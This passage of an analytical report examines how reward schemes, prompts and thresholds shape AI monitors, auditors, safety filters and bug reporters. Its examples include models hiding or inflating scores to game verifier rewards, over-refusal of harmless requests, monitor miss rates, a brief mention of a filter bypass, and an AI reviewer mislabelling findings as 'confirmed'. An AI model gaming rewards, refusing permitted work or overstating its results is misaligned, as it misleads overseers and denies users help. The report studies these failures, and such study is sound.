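The model's loss is the square of the difference between the score it gives a factor and the factor's measured effect. If the verifier chooses which factors to check without looking at the report, the model minimizes its expected loss by scoring honestly. Zhang and colleagues consider a verifier that instead checks factors in proportion to their scores. If a factor changes the answer half the time, its honest score is 0.5, but three tests can only produce a measured effect of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest report loses about 0.08 per check on average. A score of 0 brings no checks and therefore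 no loss, so the model does better by reporting 0 than by reporting the honest score.

The obvious remedy is to pay a bonus whenever the verifier checks a factor that the model has reported, whatever the check finds. Suppose that a factor has no effect at all and the model gives it a score of p. The expected gain from that factor is then

kp / (p + T) × (B − p²)

Here k is the number of checks, T is the total of the scores given to the other factors, and B is the bonus. The first part is the expected number of checks on this factor. The second is what each check earns, the bonus minus the penalty for claiming an effect that isn't there. Both parts are positive whenever p is between zero and the square root of B. So for any bonus, however small, some false score earns more from that factor than the honest score of zero (the paper's Proposition 3).

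Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and there are three checks, each of a different factor. The model honestly gives a score of 1 to each of the two factors that matter, so T is 2. The table shows what the model gains by also claiming that identity mattered.

| Score for identity (true effect: 0) | Expected checks | Earnings per check | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
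| 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | −0.31 | −0.29 |

A false claim earns the most reward at a score of about 0.38, which is high enough to prompt a check and low enough to keep the penalty below the bonus. With their own bonus, Zhang and colleagues report scores of about 0.39 for both identity and qualifications, neither of which affected the answer. An auditor rewarded in a similar way would have reason to fill its report with findings marked "possible".

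The proof considers one factor at a time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for the bonus when checks are limited. In the illustration, an honest report would leave one of the three checks unused, so the model can earn an extra bonus by making a false claim. If the verifier could make only one check in total, a check on identity would replace a check on a factor that mattered, and the model's total expected earnings would fall from 0.50 to about 0.48. In this example, false claims raise the model's expected earnings only if the verifier has checks to spare.

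Zhang and colleagues also calculated which reports would maximize a simulated agent's reward in 4,000 cases. Without the bonus, the agent gave a score of zero to 36.9% of factors even though they had an effect. With the bonus, that figure fell to 0.4%, but the agent inflated the scores of 63.1% of factors. Since 36.9% and 63.1% add up to 100%, the agent apparently reported nothing without the bonus and inflated every factor that had no effect when the bonus was added.

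The evidence from real models is weaker and concerns withholding information more than inventing it. Zhang and colleagues had five recent models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families choose from a list of possible reports. When the expected reward appeared beside each option, the models nearly always hid the factors under proportional checks and told the truth under random ones. They adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, though a model in training wouldn't need to do this.

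The paper instead recommends that the verifier set aside some checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, so that a factor with a score of zero might still be checked. With 10% of the checks set aside this way, the simulated agent was truthful about roughly 98% of factors, even without a bonus.

### Prompts that presuppose a fault

The wording of a request can also make a model report more faults. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its prompt states that the function contains a bug and asks the model to find it, which the paper defends as a realistic way for developers to use such models. A response counts as correct if it contains at least one keyword from the repaired code. This tests whether a model can locate a known bug, but not whether it can recognise working code. A response that mentions many possible problems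 also has more chances to include a keyword.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) goes further and gives the model a confident but wrong diagnosis. The code contains a bug, but the instruction, written in the tone of a human reviewer, blames a variable, loop or condition elsewhere in the code. A model that follows it will change working code and leave the bug in place. The paper calls this "blind obedience" and concludes that it can damage the code beyond recovery. A supervisor at an AI company who tells a monitor where the misconduct must be could similarly influence its report.

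*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses more neutral prompts. Jin and Chen paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 programming tasks. They used three prompts to ask five models whether the code met the stated requirement. In one prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In another, they also asked for an explanation. In the longest, they asked the model to explain any "no" and then repair the code.

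The models often rejected correct code, and they did so more when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections. This is surprising because many developers expect a model to judge more carefully when it has to give reasons. The decision rule would also predict the opposite for a busy person, since under the longest prompt a "yes" finishes the job and a "no" means writing an explanation and a repair. For a model, the extra writing is no burden, and the request for a repair may imply that something needs repairing.

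The test didn't reward the models for rejecting code, so such a reward can't explain the result. Their earlier training might have rewarded criticism, but the experiment can't show that. The models also passed some buggy code, so they weren't just applying a very low threshold for rejection. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, and newer ones may reject correct code less often. Jin and Chen's proposed remedy, which should work for any model, is to treat the suggested repair as evidence. Their filter tests both the original code and the repaired version, so the verdict doesn't rest on the model's explanation alone.

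### AI auditors of benchmarks

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic case, with newer models and longer material. It presents BenchGuard, a system that uses language models to look for mistakes in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task has an instruction, a reference solution, a script that scores answers, and a computing environment. BenchGuard gives all four to a language model to check whether they are consistent. In one faulty task, the instruction was to give chemical structures in a standard notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names.

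The prompt presupposes faults to some extent, since it tells the model to find bugs in the benchmark. It also contains rules against padding. The model must combine two findings if one repair would remove both, cite the lines that support each finding, and state its confidence. BenchGuard drops findings below 30% confidence. Nobody trained or rewarded the models for the number of findings.

Tu and colleagues ran five models on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks whose creators had confirmed 12 defects. Claude Opus 4.6 identified ten of the defects, and the other four models identified seven each. Together, the five models identified 11. These figures probably overstate what the models would catch elsewhere, because the same auditing project had uncovered the defects.

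A fairer test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark. Human experts had independently revised 17 of those tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. A language model then judged whether each finding matched one of these issues, exactly or in part. The table gives the results for each auditor, with findings that matched none of the 24 issues listed as unmatched.

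| Auditor | All findings | Issues matched exactly (of 24) | Issues matched at least in part | Unmatched findings | Unmatched but strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | 23 | 79 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | 14 | 30 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | 21 | 78 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | 19 | 45 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | 14 | 40 | 5 |

Together, the five auditors exactly matched 20 of the 24 issues. The two that reported the most findings, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, also touched on the most issues, as the CriticGPT results would suggest. But Opus had the most exact matches, with far fewer findings than either. Ranking the auditors by number of findings would have put Gemini 3.0 Flash first and Opus third.

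Some of the 272 unmatched findings were valid, but matched nothing because the experts' revisions didn't cover everything wrong with the benchmark. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 by hand. They classed 112 as complaints about scoring that showed no actual harm, 48 as objections to defensible scientific choices, 44 as requests for information that the computing environment already supplied, and 44 as valid but minor requests for clarification. The remaining 24 were strong possible inconsistencies, meaning concrete contradictions that could change an answer.

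The total of 24 counts each auditor's reports separately, so an inconsistency that all five models reported counts five times. After removing duplicates, Tu and colleagues were left with five problems. In one, the reference solution dropped two biological samples that the instruction didn't mention. All five models flagged this, but the human experts hadn't. In another, the scoring script deleted a minus sign. The number is provisional because the benchmark's creators have not confirmed these five problems, and the people who built BenchGuard sorted the findings themselves.

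The last column of the table is the most useful for judging extra flags. GPT-5.4 had 78 unmatched findings and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 30, but each had five strong ones, so the additional 48 added nothing on this measure. Flagging more did bring GPT-5.4 more matches with the experts' list, so it was still somewhat useful overall.

Running all five auditors on the 50 tasks cost less than $15, and sorting the unmatched findings took under an hour, or at most about 13 seconds each. When checking takes so little time and money, a benchmark's owner might reasonably prefer the auditor that reports too much, but a company that has to interview an employee about every flag would not.

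### A reward for flags or an inability to judge?

Some models flag too much because they can't do the task. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested six models on real software bugs. Without guidance on what kind of bug to look for, most scored no better than random guessing, which would get 25% on the paper's measure. Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini tended to call code buggy, so they caught more of the bugs but also raised more false alarms. Giving models a detailed example of a bug could help them find similar ones. These models are old, but a newer model can also flag too much if its task is hard enough.

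Such a model can look like a skilled one with a bad incentive, because both produce many false flags. A penalty for false flags reduces the count in either case, so a lower count doesn't show which problem the model had. Comparing the catch rate and the false-alarm rate before and after the change is more informative. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, tightening the threshold removed most of the false alarms and few of the real catches, which shows that the monitor could tell violations from harmless transcripts but had been flagging too freely. A monitor that flags at random can't tell them apart. If a penalty makes it flag a tenth of all transcripts instead of half, its catch rate and false-alarm rate both fall from 50% to 10%. Its flags are no more likely to be correct than before, and it now misses 90% of the violations.

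By this standard, the length bonus in CriticGPT and the unequal rewards in the maths experiments show the effect of a reward, because the rest of the set-up stayed the same and the two rates moved together along a curve. Jin and Chen's result shows the effect of a prompt. BenchGuard's unmatched findings probably have several causes, including the wording of the prompt, the models' limited knowledge of biology and gaps in the experts' list.

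Better training can also improve precision and the catch rate at the same time. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data. CriticGPT scored higher on both measures when reviewing code with naturally occurring bugs. Changing only the threshold for flagging a fault would not normally improve both.

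## Do safety filters block too much when they are judged by what they catch?

A false alarm from a safety filter usually leaves a user without an answer, but a developer who tests the filter only on harmful requests never sees this happen.

### How developers build and tune a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained one generation of its filters. The researchers first wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that divides topics into permitted and forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit high-school chemistry and forbid the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and rephrased these for variety, added harmless requests from contractors, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart.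 The harmless examples are essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could learn to treat all chemistry as forbidden.

The developer then has to choose a threshold for blocking. In several experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set it so that each filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how many attacks each filter stopped at that refusal rate, so no filter could look better just by blocking more.

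Their newest filter has the two stages described earlier. The first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refuses about 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged exchanges end in a refusal. The first stage can flag freely because its false alarms use some computing power but don't block anyone.

The filter also scores an answer while the model is still writing it, and one high score stops the rest of the answer. A long harmless answer therefore has many chances to be stopped by mistake. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues average the first stage's scores over neighbouring tokens and, in training, penalise that stage heavily for confident mistakes on harmless text.

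### Why a test needs harmless requests

A filter tested only on harmful requests gets full marks if it blocks everything, just as a monitor tested only on planted attacks does if it flags everything. The tester can correct for this by adding harmless requests and subtracting the percentage of them that the filter blocks from the percentage of harmful requests it blocks. A perfect filter then scores 100 points, and a filter that blocks everything or nothing scores zero.

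*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses this measure and shows how much the choice of harmless requests matters. One filter scored 87 points when the harmless requests were ordinary, but only 22 when they were chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. The harmful requests were the same in both tests, so the filter's false-alarm rate must have been 65 percentage points higher on the hard set. A second filter fell only from 80 points to 71. A developer who tested only with ordinary requests would have preferred the first filter, even though the second did much better on the hard set.

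### Twenty-two language models as monitors

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for 22 language models acting as monitors. The benchmark contains 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same kind of request, but only one contains misbehavior, so a monitor can't do well just by reacting to the topic.

The misbehaviour falls into three categories. Safety and permission violations include writing code with a security hole. Sycophancy and bias include cases where a model that could answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer because the prompt suggested it. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in the task, for example by inventing academic references when the prompt mentions that nobody will check them.

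As monitors, the 22 models missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaving responses, and their false-alarm rates varied about as widely. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least but raised a moderately high number of false alarms. GPT-oss-120b rarely flagged a harmless response but missed more misbehaviour than most. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. That correlation explains less than a third of the variation, so the models may also differ in skill. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both measures, while many models were worse on both than at least one other model.

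The researchers also tested two versions of the prompt. In one, the monitor gave only a verdict, and in the other it had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. The table gives the results for four of the monitors.

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
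| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

The evidence prompt told monitors to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient, but false alarms still rose for three of the four. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that having to provide evidence encourages a monitor to read too much into passages that are easy to quote. This fits Jin and Chen's finding that models rejected more correct code when they had to explain themselves. But Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, so for that model the prompt did more than lower the threshold.

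These rates would be unusable in most real monitoring, where violations are much rarer than in the benchmark. Half the benchmark's responses contain misbehavior, while the earlier example had 500 violations in 100,000 transcripts. At Gemini's rates under the evidence prompt, a monitor would catch 465 of those 500 violations and raise 57,710 false alarms.

The benchmark probably overstates the problem, since many of its harmless responses answer prompts that invited misbehaviour, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary work. Some of its labels are also doubtful, because the "harmless" response to a harmful question is one that human raters preferred to another, and it may still deserve a flag. Most of the monitors were fairly cheap models, chosen because monitoring a lot of traffic is expensive, and stronger ones may do better.

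Training a monitor on the violations that are easiest to collect can make it worse at catching others. In another experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, at first missed 59% of insecure code and wrongly flagged 29% of secure code. After training on examples of such code, it missed none and wrongly flagged 3%, but its miss rate for specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. A tester who planted only insecure code would not have detected this decline.

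Training the same model on sycophancy questions had the opposite effect. It missed at most 21% of the misbehaviour in any part of the benchmark, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless responses. This version would have ranked first of the seven in a test that contained only violations.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and it may then refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to react to the wording of those requests, including the harmless parts.

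A model can refuse too much even if every training example is labeled correctly and nobody rewarded it for refusing harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that existing remedies do little to explain why this happens.

Researchers published two of the standard tests for this problem in 2024. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both tests and two others on 21 models whose weights are public. They counted both refusals of harmless prompts and unsafe answers to harmful ones. The table shows the OR-Bench results for five of the models.

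| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts, while Qwen refused almost none. Yet Airavata gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts far more often than Qwen did. A developer who judged safety by the number of refusals would still think Airavata was very safe.

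Across the 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), unlike in AutoMonitor-Bench, probably because these models differ a lot in skill. Tightening one model's threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, but a weak model can make more of both errors than a strong one. Pooling weak and strong models can therefore hide the trade-off within each model.

The figures for unsafe answers are less certain than those for refusals. The two language models that graded the answers agreed well about refusals of harmless prompts but much less about which answers were unsafe. The five models in the table are also small, and none of the 21 models is current.

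The refusal rate depends heavily on the test, as it did for the filters in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on a set of ordinary prompts about people and groups. Refusals also affect some users more than others. On a test about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama-3-8B declined to reply to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish because its answer might seem discriminatory.

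Newer models still differ in how often they refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Both results come from the company's own tests.

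### What the published rates are percentages of

Several refusal rates are public for Anthropic's filters, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Filter | Rate | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Filter tested by Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Rise in refusals, as a share of traffic on Claude.ai |
| Filter tested by Cunningham and colleagues, December 2025 | 0.05% | Queries in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
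| Fable 5's restriction on AI development, June 2026 | About 0.03% | Traffic the company expected the restriction to affect |
| Fable 5's filters, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which a filter sends a request to a weaker model |

The third figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the fourth from Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, which cites early data from Anthropic.

The last rate counts sessions, which may each contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the second rate, which is a hundred times lower. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger the filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

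Each of these figures also counts requests that the filter was right to stop, so none is strictly a false-alarm rate. The UNU figure quoted earlier, 1 in 260 legitimate queries, seems to be the 0.38% from the first row, which is a share of all traffic. When harmful requests are very rare, the share of legitimate queries blocked is almost equal to the share of all traffic blocked, so confusing the two makes little difference here, though it would matter more for a product that attracts many attackers.

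Filters can reduce both kinds of error. Cunningham and colleagues compared their new filter with their own version of the older design. The new filter refused 0.050% of real traffic, and the older one refused 0.073%. People paid to attack the filters found about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the new one and 0.019 in the older one. The 0.005 figure is rough because it is based on a single weakness. Sharma and colleagues' filter raised the share of attacks that the system refused in automated tests from 14% to over 95%, in exchange for the 0.38-point rise in refusals.

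### How a rate below 1% affects millions of users

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and its filter blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, 950 of the blocks are correct and 49,050 are false alarms. About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter blocks fewer than one in 2,000 harmless requests.

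Each user sends 150 requests in a 30-day month. If refusals fell on users at random, about 7% of users, or 1.4 million people, would get at least one. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, about 44%, or 8.7 million people, would get at least one.

Refusals are concentrated among some users, though. A filter against chemical weapons mostly affects people who ask about chemistry. If all 50,000 daily blocks fell on 100,000 chemists, each sending five requests a day, the filter would refuse a tenth of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the model-internal classifier they use as a first stage flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. The average refusal rate across all traffic can therefore be very low even when refusals make the product much less useful to one profession.

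### How Anthropic tightened and loosened Fable 5's filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with biology and cybersecurity filters that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. When a filter blocks a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Complaints began within days. *It blocked us at 'hello'* mentions a user who couldn't get help with a security architect's résumé, and an immunologist who said that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter. Such complaints show that errors occurred, but not how often.

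Another restriction covered requests about developing advanced AI models, and at first Anthropic didn't tell users when it applied. After an outcry, the company apologised and made these blocks visible. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals. Visibility alone doesn't reduce false alarms, but it lets users report them, and nobody outside the company can count errors that users don't know about.

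Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter before loosening it. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the work involved was routine defence. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledges that this classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

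A single reported miss had made a product unavailable for almost three weeks, while the false alarms had led to complaints and an apology. A developer in that position has a strong reason to improve its catch rate first. It also has a commercial reason to limit false alarms, since users can move to a competitor. Cunningham and colleagues say the earlier filter's refusal rate and computing needs limited its practical use.

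In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It later rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

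Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it doesn't publish a catch rate from before or after the change. The rewritten rules probably made the filter better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. A looser threshold could also have produced part of the 85% reduction, and readers can't tell how much without both catch rates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its cybersecurity filter raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but triggers more often than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, a task similar to the one that caused the trouble in June.

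### Why developers accept false alarms when the harm is severe

Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". It argues that a missed request for help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe, while a false alarm sends a user to a weaker model. It adds that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

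The decision rule from earlier leads to the same conclusion. If a false block costs $1 and stopping a dangerous request is worth $10 million, the filter should block anything with more than about a one in ten million chance of being dangerous. Many ordinary questions about viruses might exceed that threshold. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it also makes each false alarm less harmful, which lowers the threshold further.

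The result depends on both amounts, and critics can dispute either. A false block that delays work on a new medicine costs far more than $1. At $10,000 per false block, the threshold rises to about one in a thousand. Stopping a dangerous request is also worth much less than $10 million if the same answer is available elsewhere, as Anthropic says it was in the June case. Without some limit on these estimates, a developer could justify blocking any subject completely by imagining a large enough harm.

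Developers can also reduce false alarms by verifying who is asking. Anthropic offers approved life-science professionals access to its models with less restrictive biology filters. A question about growing a virus is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from a verified vaccine researcher, so the company can let it through while still considering a missed threat just as serious.

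## What happens when auditors and bug hunters are paid per finding?

A bug bounty is a reward that a company or software project pays to outsiders who report security flaws. The software project curl offered bounties for almost seven years, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly published how many reports arrived and how many were correct. His figures cover the years before AI-written reports became common, the large number of false reports that followed, and the months after curl stopped paying.

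### Curl's bounty before the flood

Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and games consoles, so a serious flaw could affect billions of devices. A small team of maintainers assesses every security report alongside its other work on the code.

Curl's bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. *The curl hackerone bug bounty* (Stenberg, 2019) announced rewards of up to $2,000 for a flaw. The rewards later rose to between $500 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. Curl paid only when its team agreed that a report described a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. Ordinary bugs earned nothing, so reporters had a reason to describe them as vulnerabilities.

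Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* covers the 477 reports received in the program's first five and a half years. The team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (about 15%) and 92 as ordinary bugs (19%). Another 311 (65%) were neither, and one was still open. Researchers received $84,260 for 69 vulnerabilities, or about $1,220 each. Stenberg considered the bounty a clear success. Five people found 44 of the 69, so most of the benefit came from a few skilled researchers.

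Curl's team had a financial reason to confirm reports. In later years, a sponsor called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards, and the project received 20% of the money for each one. Yet the team turned down about five in six reports. Confirming a flaw also meant fixing it and disclosing it publicly, which probably made the team less tempted to accept doubtful reports.

### Why paying only for confirmed flaws didn't keep false reports out

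The share of valid reports fell sharply in 2025. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that by early July, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. About 20% were what he calls AI slop, meaning worthless reports written by a language model. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the people whose reports looked human. In his 2026 talk, he said the share of valid reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

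One report from May 2025 claimed a new attack on the way curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included steps to reproduce the problem, along with output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The function named in the report didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

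Under the decision rule, such reports were worth sending because a rejected report carried almost no penalty. Suppose a reporter expects curl's average payment of $1,220. Someone who spends ten hours on a report, and values each hour at $30, needs about a 25% chance of success to break even, while someone who spends $1 in time and computing to have a model write it needs less than a 0.1% chance. If one in 30 of these model-written reports succeeded, they would still bring in about $41 each on average.

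Submitting a report now took less effort, but maintainers had to work as hard as before to assess it. Stenberg had written in his earlier review of the bounty that the team could dismiss most bad reports within minutes, and that the long, plausible ones were the real burden. A language model can produce a long, plausible report as easily as a short, foolish one, and can make a minor problem sound severe. Stenberg joked that reporters labelled everything critical because of the $10,000 reward, but the curl team had never confirmed a critical flaw when he published his 2024 figures.

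The project tried several penalties before it stopped paying for reports. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found this only a mild deterrent, and some reporters argued for a label that carried no penalty. Public ridicule helped somewhat, but not enough, and banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Brockmeier also describes a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. People admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it.

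Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the bounty had by then produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which says the bounty created "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Stenberg had considered charging people to submit reports, but decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

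Bounties may have made curl's flood of reports worse, but they can't fully explain it. According to figures HackerOne gave Stenberg, report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply. An audience member at Stenberg's talk described a project that had never paid a bounty but had seen such reports increase by 600%. Stenberg also wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would have lowered the success rate even without false reports.

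### What happened after curl stopped paying

The number of reports fell in February, after curl had ended the bounty and, at the same time, moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that it was too early to say which change mattered, and that some slop was still arriving. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. Reports soon came in faster than ever, and many more of them were right.

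| Period | Bounty | Website | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | 477 in total | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Early February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | Too early to tell |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 a week | 15–16% |

In April 2026, curl received an average of one report every 20 hours, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. Using the share confirmed from Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, curl went from about one confirmed vulnerability every ten weeks in early 2025 to about 1.3 a week in April 2026, when it offered no money for reports. By late November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. That is nearly as many as during the entire bounty program,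 although the 2026 total also includes flaws from AI scans that the project had agreed to.

When a reader asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg (username bagder) answered that the project had changed nothing and the tools had changed. He doesn't claim that ending the payments drove out the people who sent junk. Almost every report in April still showed signs of AI use. If better models had replaced worse ones, false reports would have become rarer with or without a bounty.

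Other projects' experience supports that explanation. Stenberg asked on social media whether their maintainers had noticed the same change, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. These projects probably didn't all change their payment rules when curl did, so a common cause such as better models is more plausible. But the poll was informal, and it didn't compare projects that paid with projects that didn't. Ending curl's bounty may also have put off some careless reporters.

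The figures do show that valuable reports continued after the bounty ended. Before ending it, Stenberg had predicted that the best researchers would still report what they found. Researchers can also gain a reputation, or publicity for an AI security product, by finding a flaw in famous software. In February, one reporter appealed to an outside body after curl refused to give an issue a CVE (an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities). The reporter could no longer earn a bounty from curl but still wanted public credit.

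Better reports didn't reduce the team's workload. In May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that he spent almost all his days on them. Curl refused vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest. From late October, it required people to report less serious flaws publicly, partly in the hope that outsiders would help assess them. False reports were a large part of the problem in 2025, but a small team can also receive more true reports than it can handle.

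### When an AI reviewer calls its own findings confirmed

Curl also received reports from AI companies that had examined its code. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access, and in May someone else ran the model on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the results.

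The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one, which it considered minor. Three findings described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg found it a little amusing that an AI model had labelled its own findings confirmed. According to the report, the reviewing system had rechecked every finding against the code before recording it, so its own checking wasn't enough.

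The same report described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false ones. Stenberg guessed that the system used a high threshold. That may be true of the bugs, but the vulnerabilities also required judging whether an attacker could do harm. His conclusion that Mythos was mostly hype is less well supported, because the test covered one scan of one unusually well-checked project, and earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the same code.

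In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that examines important open-source software, sent curl a much longer list. The table shows how the team classified the claims in both reports.

| AI review | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Precision here depends almost entirely on what counts as a correct report. Only six of the 50 claims (12%) were vulnerabilities, but 43 (86%) identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg judged the November reports to be high quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The curl team had also become stricter about minor flaws by then, so it might have confirmed more of the reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

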